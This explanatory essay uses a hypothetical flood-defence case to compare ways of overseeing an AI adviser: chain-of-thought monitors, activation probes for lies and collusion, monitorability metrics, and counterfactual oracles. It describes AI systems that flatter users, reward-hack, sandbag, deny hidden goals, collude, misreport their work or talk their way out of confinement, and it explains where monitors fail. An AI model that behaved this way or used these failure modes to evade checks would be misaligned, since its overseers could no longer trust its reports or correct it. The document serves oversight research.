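# Monitoring an AI adviser versus evaluating its answers

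## What an overseer can examine: the adviser, the channel and the answer

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends something, such as a treatment, a contract clause or a design, for somebody else to carry out. Most advisers today are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. When the adviser knows more about the subject than the people it advises, they have to decide whether to rely on an answer they could not have produced, as a patient does with a doctor or a jury with an expert witness. The overseer is the person, team or trusted program that makes this decision, and it has two ways to do so. Monitoring means gathering evidence about the adviser and the channel through which it communicates. Output evaluation means judging the correctness or value of the answer itself, whatever produced it.

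The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), describes two ways to evaluate whether the output O of some process P has a property X. An evaluation is output-focused to the extent that it looks at O, and process-focused to the extent that it looks at P. His example is checking whether a string theory textbook is broadly accurate and up to date. A reader can evaluate the output by working through the physics or, if they can't follow it, evaluate the process by looking at the professors' reputations and the peer review. Carlsmith was writing about AI systems that do alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend), but the distinction applies to any advice.

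In practice, the two kinds of evidence are usually mixed. Carlsmith imagines a detective who hears a suspect, Bob, give a detailed and consistent alibi. The detective believes it partly because of the detail and partly because of a belief about Bob, who seems unlikely to be able to invent so much without contradicting himself. If a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, told the same story word for word, the detail would be weak evidence because a superintelligence could easily make it up. An overseer who thinks she is judging only the answer may therefore be relying on an unstated belief about its author. This matters for AI advice because people learned the usual signs of a trustworthy text (it is specific, it is consistent, it anticipates objections) from human authors.

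Philosophers had already worked on the human version of the problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can justifiably trust one of two experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Only the arguments show the novice the reasons for a claim, and the novice can use even these in two ways. In direct justification, the novice comes to see that the premises are true and support the conclusion. In indirect justification, the novice cannot assess the premises but notices that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, and infers that the better debater probably knows more. This is an inference about the expert, even though the evidence for it is the text of the argument. Goldman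 thought the inference was delicate, because a well-coached witness can be quick and smooth without knowing much.

Facts about the source can also remove the reason to believe a claim that seemed credible. Goldman describes someone sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed, listening to a voice name the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe what he hears until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and facing away from the road.

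### A city asks about flood defences

Suppose a coastal city asks an AI adviser which of three flood defences to build: a movable barrier across the river mouth, higher walls along the waterfront, or restored marshland to absorb storm water. The adviser recommends the barrier in a sixty-page answer. The city's engineers are competent, but none of them has designed a barrier, and the storm that would test it may not come for fifty years. Property X is that the barrier protects the city better for its cost than the walls or the marsh would.

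Carlsmith's P has two parts here: the system that does the computing and the channel by which anything gets out of it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), names four surfaces on which oversight can work: a model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its external actions, and its communication with other AI systems. Activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer, belong to the system. The chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers, belongs to the channel, as do messages to other AI systems. External actions are harder to place, for a reason explained below.

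To examine the system, the city could ask its developer how it trained the adviser and who stood to gain from the result. Researchers with access to the activations could look for signs that the adviser represents its own cost estimate as false. The city could also ask the adviser about defences that other ports built decades ago, whose performance is on record. A good score would be process evidence about the new answer, and its value would depend on how well the adviser's conduct on questions people can check predicts its conduct on questions they cannot.

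In the channel, the overseer could read the adviser's chain of thought about the marsh and see why it dropped that option. If the adviser had a second AI system run the storm simulations, the overseer could compare the instructions it sent with the answer's description of the simulations. Older systems gave overseers less of this material to examine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recounts that oversight of those systems focused on whether a single output, such as a risk score, was correct. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, produce intermediate actions faster than people can meaningfully review them, and may give misleading accounts of what they did.

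An overseer can also examine the answer itself. Engineers could check the tide records in the sixty pages against the originals, redo the cost calculations, or commission a second flood model from a firm that has never seen the adviser's. These checks would be equally strong no matter who or what had written the pages.

The boundary of the process P is partly a matter of choice. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe a factory line with a human quality inspector, which a manager can treat either as a machine plus an overseer or as one system that includes a human. Similarly, if an AI developer has a second model screen every answer before release, the developer may call that output evaluation, but for the city the screening model is part of the process, and the city needs evidence that the screening works.

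### Error, approval and deception

The adviser may recommend the wrong flood defence because of an honest mistake, such as misreading a tide gauge or using a storm model that fits another coast. A monitor that looks only for bad intent will miss this mistake because there is no bad intent behind it. The mistake may well be visible in the chain of thought, but the monitor needs to know some hydraulics to recognise it, and checking the reasoning with that knowledge is evaluating the work.

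An answer can also go wrong because it is shaped to win approval. The mayor's request mentions that she has always liked the barrier, and the adviser makes a slightly stronger case for it than the data support. This is usually called sycophancy. Carlsmith applies the term to any content that plays to the biases and flaws of the evaluation process. The AI developer Anthropic, in a 2026 list of ten alignment failures, uses it more narrowly, for caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. Reward hacking is a related but cruder failure in which the system cheats to get a good evaluation, for instance by writing code that bypasses the tests meant to check it. Training that rewards what evaluators like is enough to produce either failure, even if the system has no plan against anybody, and the resulting faults will tend to lie where those evaluators are weakest. This makes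 output evaluation harder, because a mayor who wants the barrier is a poor judge of whether the case for it is too strong.

Deliberate deception is the remaining source. An adversarial adviser tries to make its overseer accept bad answers or miss good ones. Carlsmith uses the term "scheming" for AI systems that actively work against people in pursuit of power. The adviser might, for example, favour the barrier because it expects to run the barrier's control software. It could place one false assumption in an appendix that the engineers are unlikely to open. It could also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability, by withholding a fourth, better design it had worked out. If it did only that, the sixty pages would contain no false sentence for an evaluator to find.

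How useful a check is depends on whether the adviser's errors are innocent or deliberate. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager whose code review would catch an employee's innocent bugs but miss bugs the employee wanted to hide. That review is enough if the manager also has good reason to think the employee is hiding nothing. Similarly, an engineer who finds that the answer understates the barrier's cost by a fifth can correct the figure without knowing the cause, but needs to know the cause to guess what else is wrong. An adviser that misread one table may have misread others, more or less at random, while one that lied may have put further errors in the places nobody has looked.

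### Reasoning as evidence and advice as action

An overseer can use an adviser's written reasoning both to evaluate its answer and to monitor the adviser. Suppose the chain of thought contains a calculation of the damage that each defence would prevent. An engineer can check that calculation, and if the data are right and the steps hold, it supports the barrier whether or not the adviser's choice rested on it. This check is output evaluation, even though the text comes before the answer. Now suppose the chain of thought also contains a remark that the mayor will be pleased. That remark is evidence about the adviser, not about floods, and it is good evidence only if the written text has some connection with what produced the answer.

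There is reason to expect such a connection, at least on hard problems. According to Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, present-day models must use their written reasoning as working memory once a task needs a long enough series of steps. They add that other relevant reasoning may never appear in it. An incomplete record can still be useful. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, distinguish faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer, from monitorability, how well an observer can detect a stated property of the model's behaviour from what the observer sees. A model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4 is not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires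 Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) likewise treats the step from internal computation to written reasoning and the step from written reasoning to an outside monitor as having separate limits. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports recent evidence that the most advanced models are becoming harder to understand through their written reasoning.

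The two uses of the text can interfere with each other. In a training method called process supervision, developers reward a model for the reasoning steps themselves, for example when the steps are valid. They are then evaluating the chain of thought as work, and Korbak and colleagues warn that this may make it reflect less faithfully how the model reaches its decisions.

Monitoring an AI system's actions is a way to monitor the system itself when it is an agent that can move money or delete files, but not when it only gives advice. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, the full report behind UK AISI's list, regard action-only monitoring as a minimum, which works for tasks where harmful actions are "obviously incriminating". Unlike a transfer to an unknown account, a recommendation to build a barrier is not incriminating. The flood adviser's only action is to give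 advice, so a monitor of its actions can only read the sixty pages and judge whether they are any good, which is what an output evaluator does.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) model a prompt as leading to a chain of thought, and the two together as leading to O, a single symbol for the "final action/answer". Their output monitor estimates the property of interest from the prompt and O, while their chain-of-thought monitor estimates it from the prompt and the reasoning, without access to O. They assume that the property depends only on O and perhaps the prompt, so a perfect output monitor would not need the reasoning. The reasoning is still worth reading because real evaluators are far from perfect, and because some properties fall outside the assumption. For example, the figure an adviser gives does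 not determine whether it understated the cost on purpose.

An evaluator who sees only the final answer can be at a disadvantage. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run their computation through the same layers repeatedly, and compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the action, or every message. The action-only monitors did much worse. In some examples, the explanation in the final answer became shorter or disappeared as the number of passes grew, which gave those monitors less information, though this did not happen consistently across prompts.

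### Counting what a check catches

Manheim and Homewood's basic requirement for oversight is the ability to detect failures. This requirement applies whether an overseer examines the adviser, the channel or the answer. Recall and the false alarm rate describe that ability. Recall is the share of bad cases that a check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good cases that it flags by mistake.

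If 100 of 10,000 answers are bad, a check with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate catches 90 of them and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 good answers. Only 90 of the 585 flagged answers are bad, or about 15%, so most alarms are false even though both rates look respectable. The check is still useful because only 10 of the 9,415 answers it passes are bad, roughly one in 940, compared with one in 100 before the check.

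The 15% depends heavily on the base rate, the share of answers that are bad to begin with. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). The same check gives very different results as b changes:

| Bad answers in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Good answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 450 | 67% |
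| 100 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | about 500 | 2% |

Whether 495 false alarms are tolerable depends on what the overseer does with flagged answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when sampling the model again is cheap. Running the flood adviser a second time costs the city almost nothing, but sending each flagged answer to an independent engineering firm for two months would exhaust the budget long before the overseer reached the ninety answers that needed review.

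Recall is also an average over the bad cases used to measure it. Honest errors may resemble those cases closely enough for the average to apply to them. But an adversarial adviser that can predict the check will give bad answers of the kind that make up the 10% the check misses, so the check's effective recall against it could be close to zero. Korbak and colleagues therefore suggest testing monitors with a red team, a group that plays the adversary.

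Recall is harder to measure than false alarms, because an overseer can find false alarms by reviewing the flagged answers, but measuring recall requires knowing about bad answers that nobody flagged. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, found this gap in the figures that companies publish about monitoring the AI agents they use internally. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any human sees it, and the company does not report how many get through. The city is in a worse position than either company. It could plant errors in old flood reports and count how many its engineers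 find, but this would test only for errors that somebody in the city had thought of.

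## Monitoring a system's reasoning and internal states

An overseer who wants evidence about the adviser as well as its answer needs a record to examine. Each of the four surfaces that UK AISI lists supplies a different record, and the city could use each one to monitor the flood adviser.

| Surface | What the overseer records | What reads the record | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | Lists of numbers from inside the network, for each word or word fragment it processes | A small classifier, or a model that translates activations into sentences | The adviser represents its own cost estimate as false |
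| Chain of thought | The text written before the answer | Another language model, or a person | The adviser dropped the marsh because the mayor likes the barrier |
| External actions | Tool calls, their results and the final answer | Another language model, or a person | The adviser never opened the tide records it cites |
| Messages between agents | Text or numbers passed from one AI system to another, and what the receiver did next | A model that reads the whole exchange, or classifiers attached to every agent | The adviser told the simulation agent to leave out the worst storms |

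A recommendation gives a monitor of actions little to examine, but many advisers search files and run calculations before they answer, and those steps leave a log. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in such logs from its tests of AI capabilities. The monitor reads a model's full sequence of reasoning and actions and labels the whole run and the individual actions. The institute checked it against cases of cheating that people had found by hand, and still treats its counts as lower bounds. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents in a similar way. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor is built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, examines tool use and reasoning after each session ends, and sends suspicious cases to people. That delay matters less for advice than for an agent that moves money, because the city has months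 between receiving the answer and pouring any concrete.

Messages between agents are easy to read if they are in ordinary language, but the reasons for a recommendation may be scattered among them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no single log then holds the full chain of reasoning. Agents can also exchange vectors, long lists of numbers taken directly from their internal states. These carry far more information per message than a sentence does, as *Beyond tokens* (2026) explains, but people need extra tools to interpret them. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) proposes storing each private vector with the receiver's next public action. A monitor can then check whether the message was unusual and whether it moved the receiver towards a harmful action, even if nobody can translate it.

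### Training and using a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests to Gemini, Google's language model, for help with cyberattacks.

1. The developers collect texts and label each one, with 1 for a request to help with an attack and 0 for a harmless request.
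2. They run every text through the language model and save the activations at one layer near the middle of the network. Each of the n tokens (words or word fragments) in a text gives one vector x.
3. The probe multiplies each vector by a list of weights w and averages the results over the text, which gives s = (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ) / n.
4. A standard function turns s into a score between 0 and 1, namely 1 / (1 + e^−(s + c)), where c is a constant. The developers adjust w and c until the scores come as close as possible to the labels.
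5. They choose a threshold on a separate set of texts. From then on, the language model processes each new request as it would anyway, the probe scores the activations, and a score above the threshold triggers a response such as blocking the request.

Suppose a text has three tokens whose values of w·x are −1, 0 and 4, and c is −0.5. The average is 1, the score is 0.62, and a threshold of 0.5 flags the text. If the text instead has 300 tokens, one with a value of 4 and the rest with −1, the score drops to 0.18 and the text passes. A probe could miss one false assumption in the appendix of a sixty-page answer for the same reason. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, and that probes did better when they used the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text instead of the overall average.

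Probes take little extra compute because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model that read only the requests for which the probe's score was inconclusive. The combination used the language model less than 10% of the time and missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. Google now uses probes like these in Gemini, although the techniques did little against attackers who kept adapting their requests.

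An overseer monitoring an adviser needs a probe for something other than dangerous requests. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that the model itself believes to be false. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain such a falsehood. In most of the transcripts, an answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no reply that is either true or false. Because the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript, the researchers could label it without knowing anything about the particular model. When they used a probe, they often scored both "Yes" and "No" as the model's reply to such a question and took the difference, which cancels out whatever the context contributes to both scores.

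They tested the probes on AI agents that did an ordinary job while secretly carrying out a harmful task. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In SHADE-Arena, a set of test environments, the best probe reached 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The gap was much larger at a strict threshold. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor did.

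In another test, closer to the problem of a biased adviser, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer questions about computer chips towards renting from Bird Labs, an invented cloud company, and to deny doing so. The model did this only when its instructions marked the user as a business customer. A reader cannot tell from the text that the denial is false, because an honest model would write the same thing. The probe caught 94% of these false denials, with a false alarm rate of 2%. When the instructions marked the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. The researchers suggest that in this role the model may not "believe" it has the goal of promoting Bird Labs. An overseer who questions an adviser in a setting where it behaves normally could therefore miss its bias in other settings.

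It is also unclear how much of this requires a probe. The researchers compared their probes with a simpler signal, the probability that the model itself assigns to admitting a lie when asked. Across eight models with hidden goals, that signal had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of their strongest probes. Both methods provide evidence only about what the model believes. If the flood adviser misreads a tide gauge, the resulting error in its cost estimate is not a lie. Taylor, the lead author of UK AISI's full report, says that flaws a model is unaware of are usually much harder to catch. The probes are also not designed to detect statements that are true but misleading.

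### What a probe has learned

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples in its training data, which may not be what its developers intended. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes cases in which probes scored around 0.37, well below chance, on models that had been trained further or instructed to deceive. The paper attributes this to training data that contained only compliant, truthful answers. In such data the true answer and the model's answer always match, so the probe cannot learn to tell them apart. In a controlled test, probes trained on both compliant and deceptive answers scored 1.000 at the network's final layer, while probes trained only on compliant answers scored near zero.

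Work on collusion between AI agents had a similar problem. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 for probes that look for collusion in several agents' activations. But in the published tests, every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, therefore added agents that received the instruction and refused it. Their simulated committees of three to eight agents discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between a fair option and the one the colluders want. A published probe could not tell the refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). A new probe, trained with refusers among its innocent examples, scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the model's input.

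The agents' activations did contain some information about the decision to collude. When Mohsin and Rahman gave all the agents the same prompt and let each choose whether to collude, a probe separated those that joined from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.73, again with the instruction removed. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 45% of the attempts. The best monitor the researchers could build from the agents' public positions did far worse, catching 5%, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote.

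The city would face the same difficulty if it trained a probe on advisers instructed to favour the barrier. The probe might detect the instruction and miss an adviser that favoured the barrier for its own reasons. Probes do not always fail this way. Mohsin and Rahman's probes detected agents whose collusive goal came from training, without any instruction (AUROC 0.995), but the city would have to test whether its own probe could do the same.

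Other tools translate activations into ordinary sentences, so an overseer can ask open questions about them without deciding in advance what to look for. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cautions that these tools can only report information encoded in the activations they receive, and that their output is sometimes made up. Taylor and colleagues consider methods that look inside a model a promising fallback, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

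### Measuring monitorability

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a language model that reads the adviser's reasoning and answers a question about it, such as whether the adviser changed its conclusion to please someone. Korbak and colleagues explain why the reasoning may reveal more than the answer. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, and the score usually depends on the final answer. Training then affects the reasoning only through its contribution to that score, so the reasoning can contain things that would lower the score if they appeared in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

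To measure how much a monitor detects, researchers need cases in which they already know something about the model's behaviour. At OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues built 13 evaluations for this purpose in *Monitoring Monitorability*, using three methods to establish the facts about that behaviour.

An intervention evaluation changes one thing in the prompt and tests whether the monitor can detect its influence. For example, researchers might add a line to a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor has indicated the answer is D, then compare how often the model picks D with and without that line. The monitor then judges from the model's output whether the line influenced the answer. The city could run the same comparison itself by submitting its question with and without the sentence about the mayor's preference.

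A process evaluation uses problems that have only a few known methods for reaching the right answer. In one problem, the model has to find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given its average lifetime and how far it travels. Physicists listed three acceptable methods, one of which uses the Lorentz factor from special relativity. If the model gets the answer right, it has almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find evidence of the one it used.

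In an outcome-property evaluation, the result itself shows that the behaviour occurred. The researchers set an impossible programming task, such as one that demands an unachievable running time. If the model's program passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to find signs of the cheating.

The researchers score monitors with a measure they call g-mean², which multiplies the share of bad cases flagged by the share of good cases passed. With r for recall and f for the false alarm rate:

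g-mean² = r × (1 − f)

A check with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. The formula does not include the base rate, so the measure allows a fair comparison between models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, the city cannot tell from the score how many of its alarms will be false.

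Intervention evaluations need a correction because a model that picks D after the hint might have picked it anyway. Suppose the model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then account for at least (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85, or 71%, of the D answers in the hinted runs. A monitor that flags at least 71% of those answers gets a recall score of 1, and one that flags 60% gets 0.60 / 0.71 = 0.85. For good cases, the researchers take the geometric mean of the shares passed in the hinted and unhinted runs, so a monitor cannot make up for failures in one group by doing well in the other. If those shares are 0.81 and 1.00, the geometric mean is 0.90 and the final score is 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.77.

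This correction is lenient. The 85% could come from a model that follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. The hint would then cause 0.80 / 0.85, or 94%, of the D answers, yet a monitor that flagged 71% of them would still receive a perfect score.

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. A buyer of advice can therefore choose a smaller model that reasons for longer, which can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor. This choice requires extra computing and slightly lowers capability, a trade-off that OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls a "monitorability tax". Weaker monitors also improved when they reasoned for longer about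 a stronger model, and they improved faster if they could see its chain of thought. Asking the model a follow-up question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" helped too, mostly because its reasoning about the question revealed more than its answer did.

Two of the weak results are relevant to AI advisers. OpenAI found very low monitorability in an evaluation of sycophancy, in which a model judges whether somebody in a real anecdote behaved badly and may side with the user. Monitors also missed real cases in which a model claimed to have finished a task it could not do. Guan and colleagues think this is because such a lie takes no reasoning, so the chain of thought may not show it. An adviser that overstates its confidence or leans slightly towards the mayor's view may not need to reason about it either.

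The researchers also followed two large training runs and saw no lasting decline in monitorability, though later evidence about newer models is less reassuring.

### Visibility, faithfulness, localizability and monitorability

A monitor's score does not explain why the monitor succeeds or fails. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* distinguishes faithfulness and monitorability from visibility and localizability. Reasoning is visible if an observer can access it, whether or not it is faithful to the computation behind the answer. A behaviour is localizable if researchers can find a compact part of the network that they can alter to change the behaviour predictably. A behaviour is monitorable if a given kind of monitor detects it in new cases better than a simple baseline does.

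An adviser's reasoning may be only partly visible. Some developers release only a summary of the chain of thought, which can leave out the hedging and self-correction that would have shown the city how unsure the adviser was.

A case study on computer security shows that a monitor can fail even when some evidence connects the reasoning to the computation. DeepSeek-14B, an openly available reasoning model, analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. Probes could recover from its activations whether its reasoning had identified a flaw, but a classifier that read only the text did about as well. The researchers then neutralised the direction the probe had found in the activations. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralised random directions, which is modest evidence that the direction influenced the answer.

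A jury of three OpenAI models then judged these analyses with access to the code, the reasoning, the answer and the correct reference answer. Its exact accuracy was 0.42, while labelling every analysis correct would have scored 0.53. Across DeepSeek-14B and two other models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case it accepted a claim that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would cause a program to copy more than it had room for. The explanation was coherent but wrong, because the functions that measure and copy the text stop at the same character. Human experts given the same material agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either of them, so the jury failed to use information that was available to it.

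The other case study had the opposite result. The researchers gave DeepSeek-14B 398 factual questions and added a false claim that an expert endorsed one of the wrong options. The model chose the endorsed option 112 times. A monitor correctly classified all 22 cases in a test set as swayed or not swayed. The researchers then tried to find where in the network the endorsement took effect. They copied activations from a run without the endorsement into a run with it, to see whether the correct answer came back. Seven variations of this method failed to isolate a compact site. Most of the reasoning traces mentioned the expert, but it remained unknown whether they faithfully reflected how the model reached its answers.

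### Do monitors read the argument or the conclusion?

The perfect score on those 22 cases is less impressive than it looks, because the monitor had the correct answer and a rule that checked only the model's final answer would have done equally well. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much of a monitor's apparent skill comes from this kind of shortcut.

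In one study, three language models answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, producing 237 solutions in numbered steps. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions for errors, two language models debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the solutions, 130 had a right answer and sound reasoning, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer despite an error in the reasoning. Those 24 matter most because a monitor that checks only the answer will pass them all.

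Eight language models, acting as monitors, had to report whether a solution contained an error and, if so, which step went wrong first. They did this without being shown the correct answer, with it presented as an unverified suggestion, and with it certified as correct. The certified version came with a warning that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning.

Giving the monitors the certified answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796 (the mean of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed). A rule that flags every solution with a wrong final answer would have scored 0.888 without checking the physics. The monitors' ability to name the exact step of the first error rose less, from 0.261 to 0.379. Recall rose by 0.299 on solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but flawed reasoning, it changed by −0.083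 (95% interval −0.196 to 0.030), so there was no evidence that the certified answer helped the monitors catch these.

Most of the errors in those 24 solutions were minor. Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or were later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the requested answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of them, the model had to say whether a resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when a mute is added to the bridge. It correctly answered that the frequency falls, but its argument was about an amplitude instead.

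Because they had only 24 solutions, the researchers also ran a more direct test on seven of the monitors. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers, left the reasoning unchanged, and certified each solution's own wrong answer as correct. The share of solutions flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true certificate and 0.389 lower than when monitors were given no answer. In 177 instances, a monitor given no answer had found the exact step where a solution first went wrong. The monitors passed the solution in 98 of those instances with the false certificate, compared with 2 with the true one.

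The reverse swap had a similar effect. When the researchers paired 50 sound solutions with a false certified answer, the share that the monitors flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitors marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong, rather than just reporting that the answers disagreed, even though the reference labels showed no error there.

False certificates also misled more capable monitors. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the eight monitors when given no answer, flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions in that condition but 19% when a false certificate agreed with them. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a certificate is reasonable if the certificate is reliable. But a high score is then weak evidence that the monitor can check an argument. Certificates can also be wrong by accident. Of the 99 exam questions the researchers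 reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. The errors in the solutions were ordinary mistakes, not attempts by a model to evade a monitor.

The city has no certified answer about its flood defences, but it may have a substitute, such as a consultant's earlier report that also favoured the barrier. A monitor given that report may pass reasoning it would otherwise have flagged, so it should review the adviser's argument before it sees anyone else's conclusion. When monitors had not seen another conclusion, Fable 5 flagged 73% of all the flawed physics solutions and 4% of the sound ones, while the weakest monitors did barely better than chance.

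## Restricting what an adviser can communicate

An overseer can limit the harm a dishonest adviser could do without looking for signs of dishonesty, either by restricting what the adviser can communicate or by removing whatever it gains from misleading people. Much of the work on this idea predates today's language models and concerns oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes an oracle as a confined system that has no physical manipulators and exchanges only text messages with people. Its developers could put it in a shielded box inside a concrete bunker.

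The bunker does not stop the oracle from persuading people. The paper describes an informal experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and tried to talk gatekeepers into releasing him. Each gatekeeper would receive $10 for refusing, but three out of five let him out. Five role-plays prove little about real systems. Even without persuading anyone, though, an oracle could supply a useful technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off.

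The flood adviser is already close to an oracle, since its only action is to give advice. Even if its computer were perfectly sealed, its sixty pages would still influence what the city builds, as the city intended. That influence can also distort its predictions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that a system rewarded for correct answers has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. If the adviser predicts that waterfront property will lose value, buyers may stay away and make the prediction true.

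### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs for an oracle that may be arbitrarily intelligent and would escape if it could. One of them, the counterfactual oracle, works like this:

1. The overseer asks for a quantity F that somebody can measure later, such as next year's flood damage.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
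3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. It does so with a small probability, say 1%.
4. If the device does not erase the answer, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then does the overseer read the answer.
5. If the device does erase the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

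The reward rule is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle gets the best expected score by giving its honest expectation of F. One such rule is −(F − o)², which gives

expected reward = P(erasure) × expected value of −(F − o)² when nobody reads the answer.

Only the cases where nobody reads the answer contribute to this sum, and an unread answer cannot change F. The oracle can therefore raise its expected reward only by moving o closer to the average value of F in those cases.

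Suppose that, without any forecast, next year's damage would be $20 million with probability 3/4 and $60 million with probability 1/4. The average is $30 million, and answering 30 gives an expected squared error of 300, compared with 400 for answering 20 and 1,200 for answering 60. An oracle that cares only about this reward would gain nothing by answering 60 to frighten the city into handing over control of its pumps, because its reward would already be fixed at zero when the city read the answer.

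The drawback is that the oracle predicts a world in which nobody has read its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read it, a company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would otherwise earn 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. As training went on, the network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on predictions that people read.

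This is the right kind of answer for warnings. Holtman (2021) notes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because somebody acted on them. The city wants to know how much damage to expect if it does nothing new, so that it can prevent that damage.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that, for other questions, the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because people who ask a question know they will read the answer. The alternative is to ask for an answer that remains true after it is published. For the company above, that answer is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But some questions have several such answers. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, where either 10% or 90% would come true if given as the answer,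 so the oracle would determine her chances by choosing between them.

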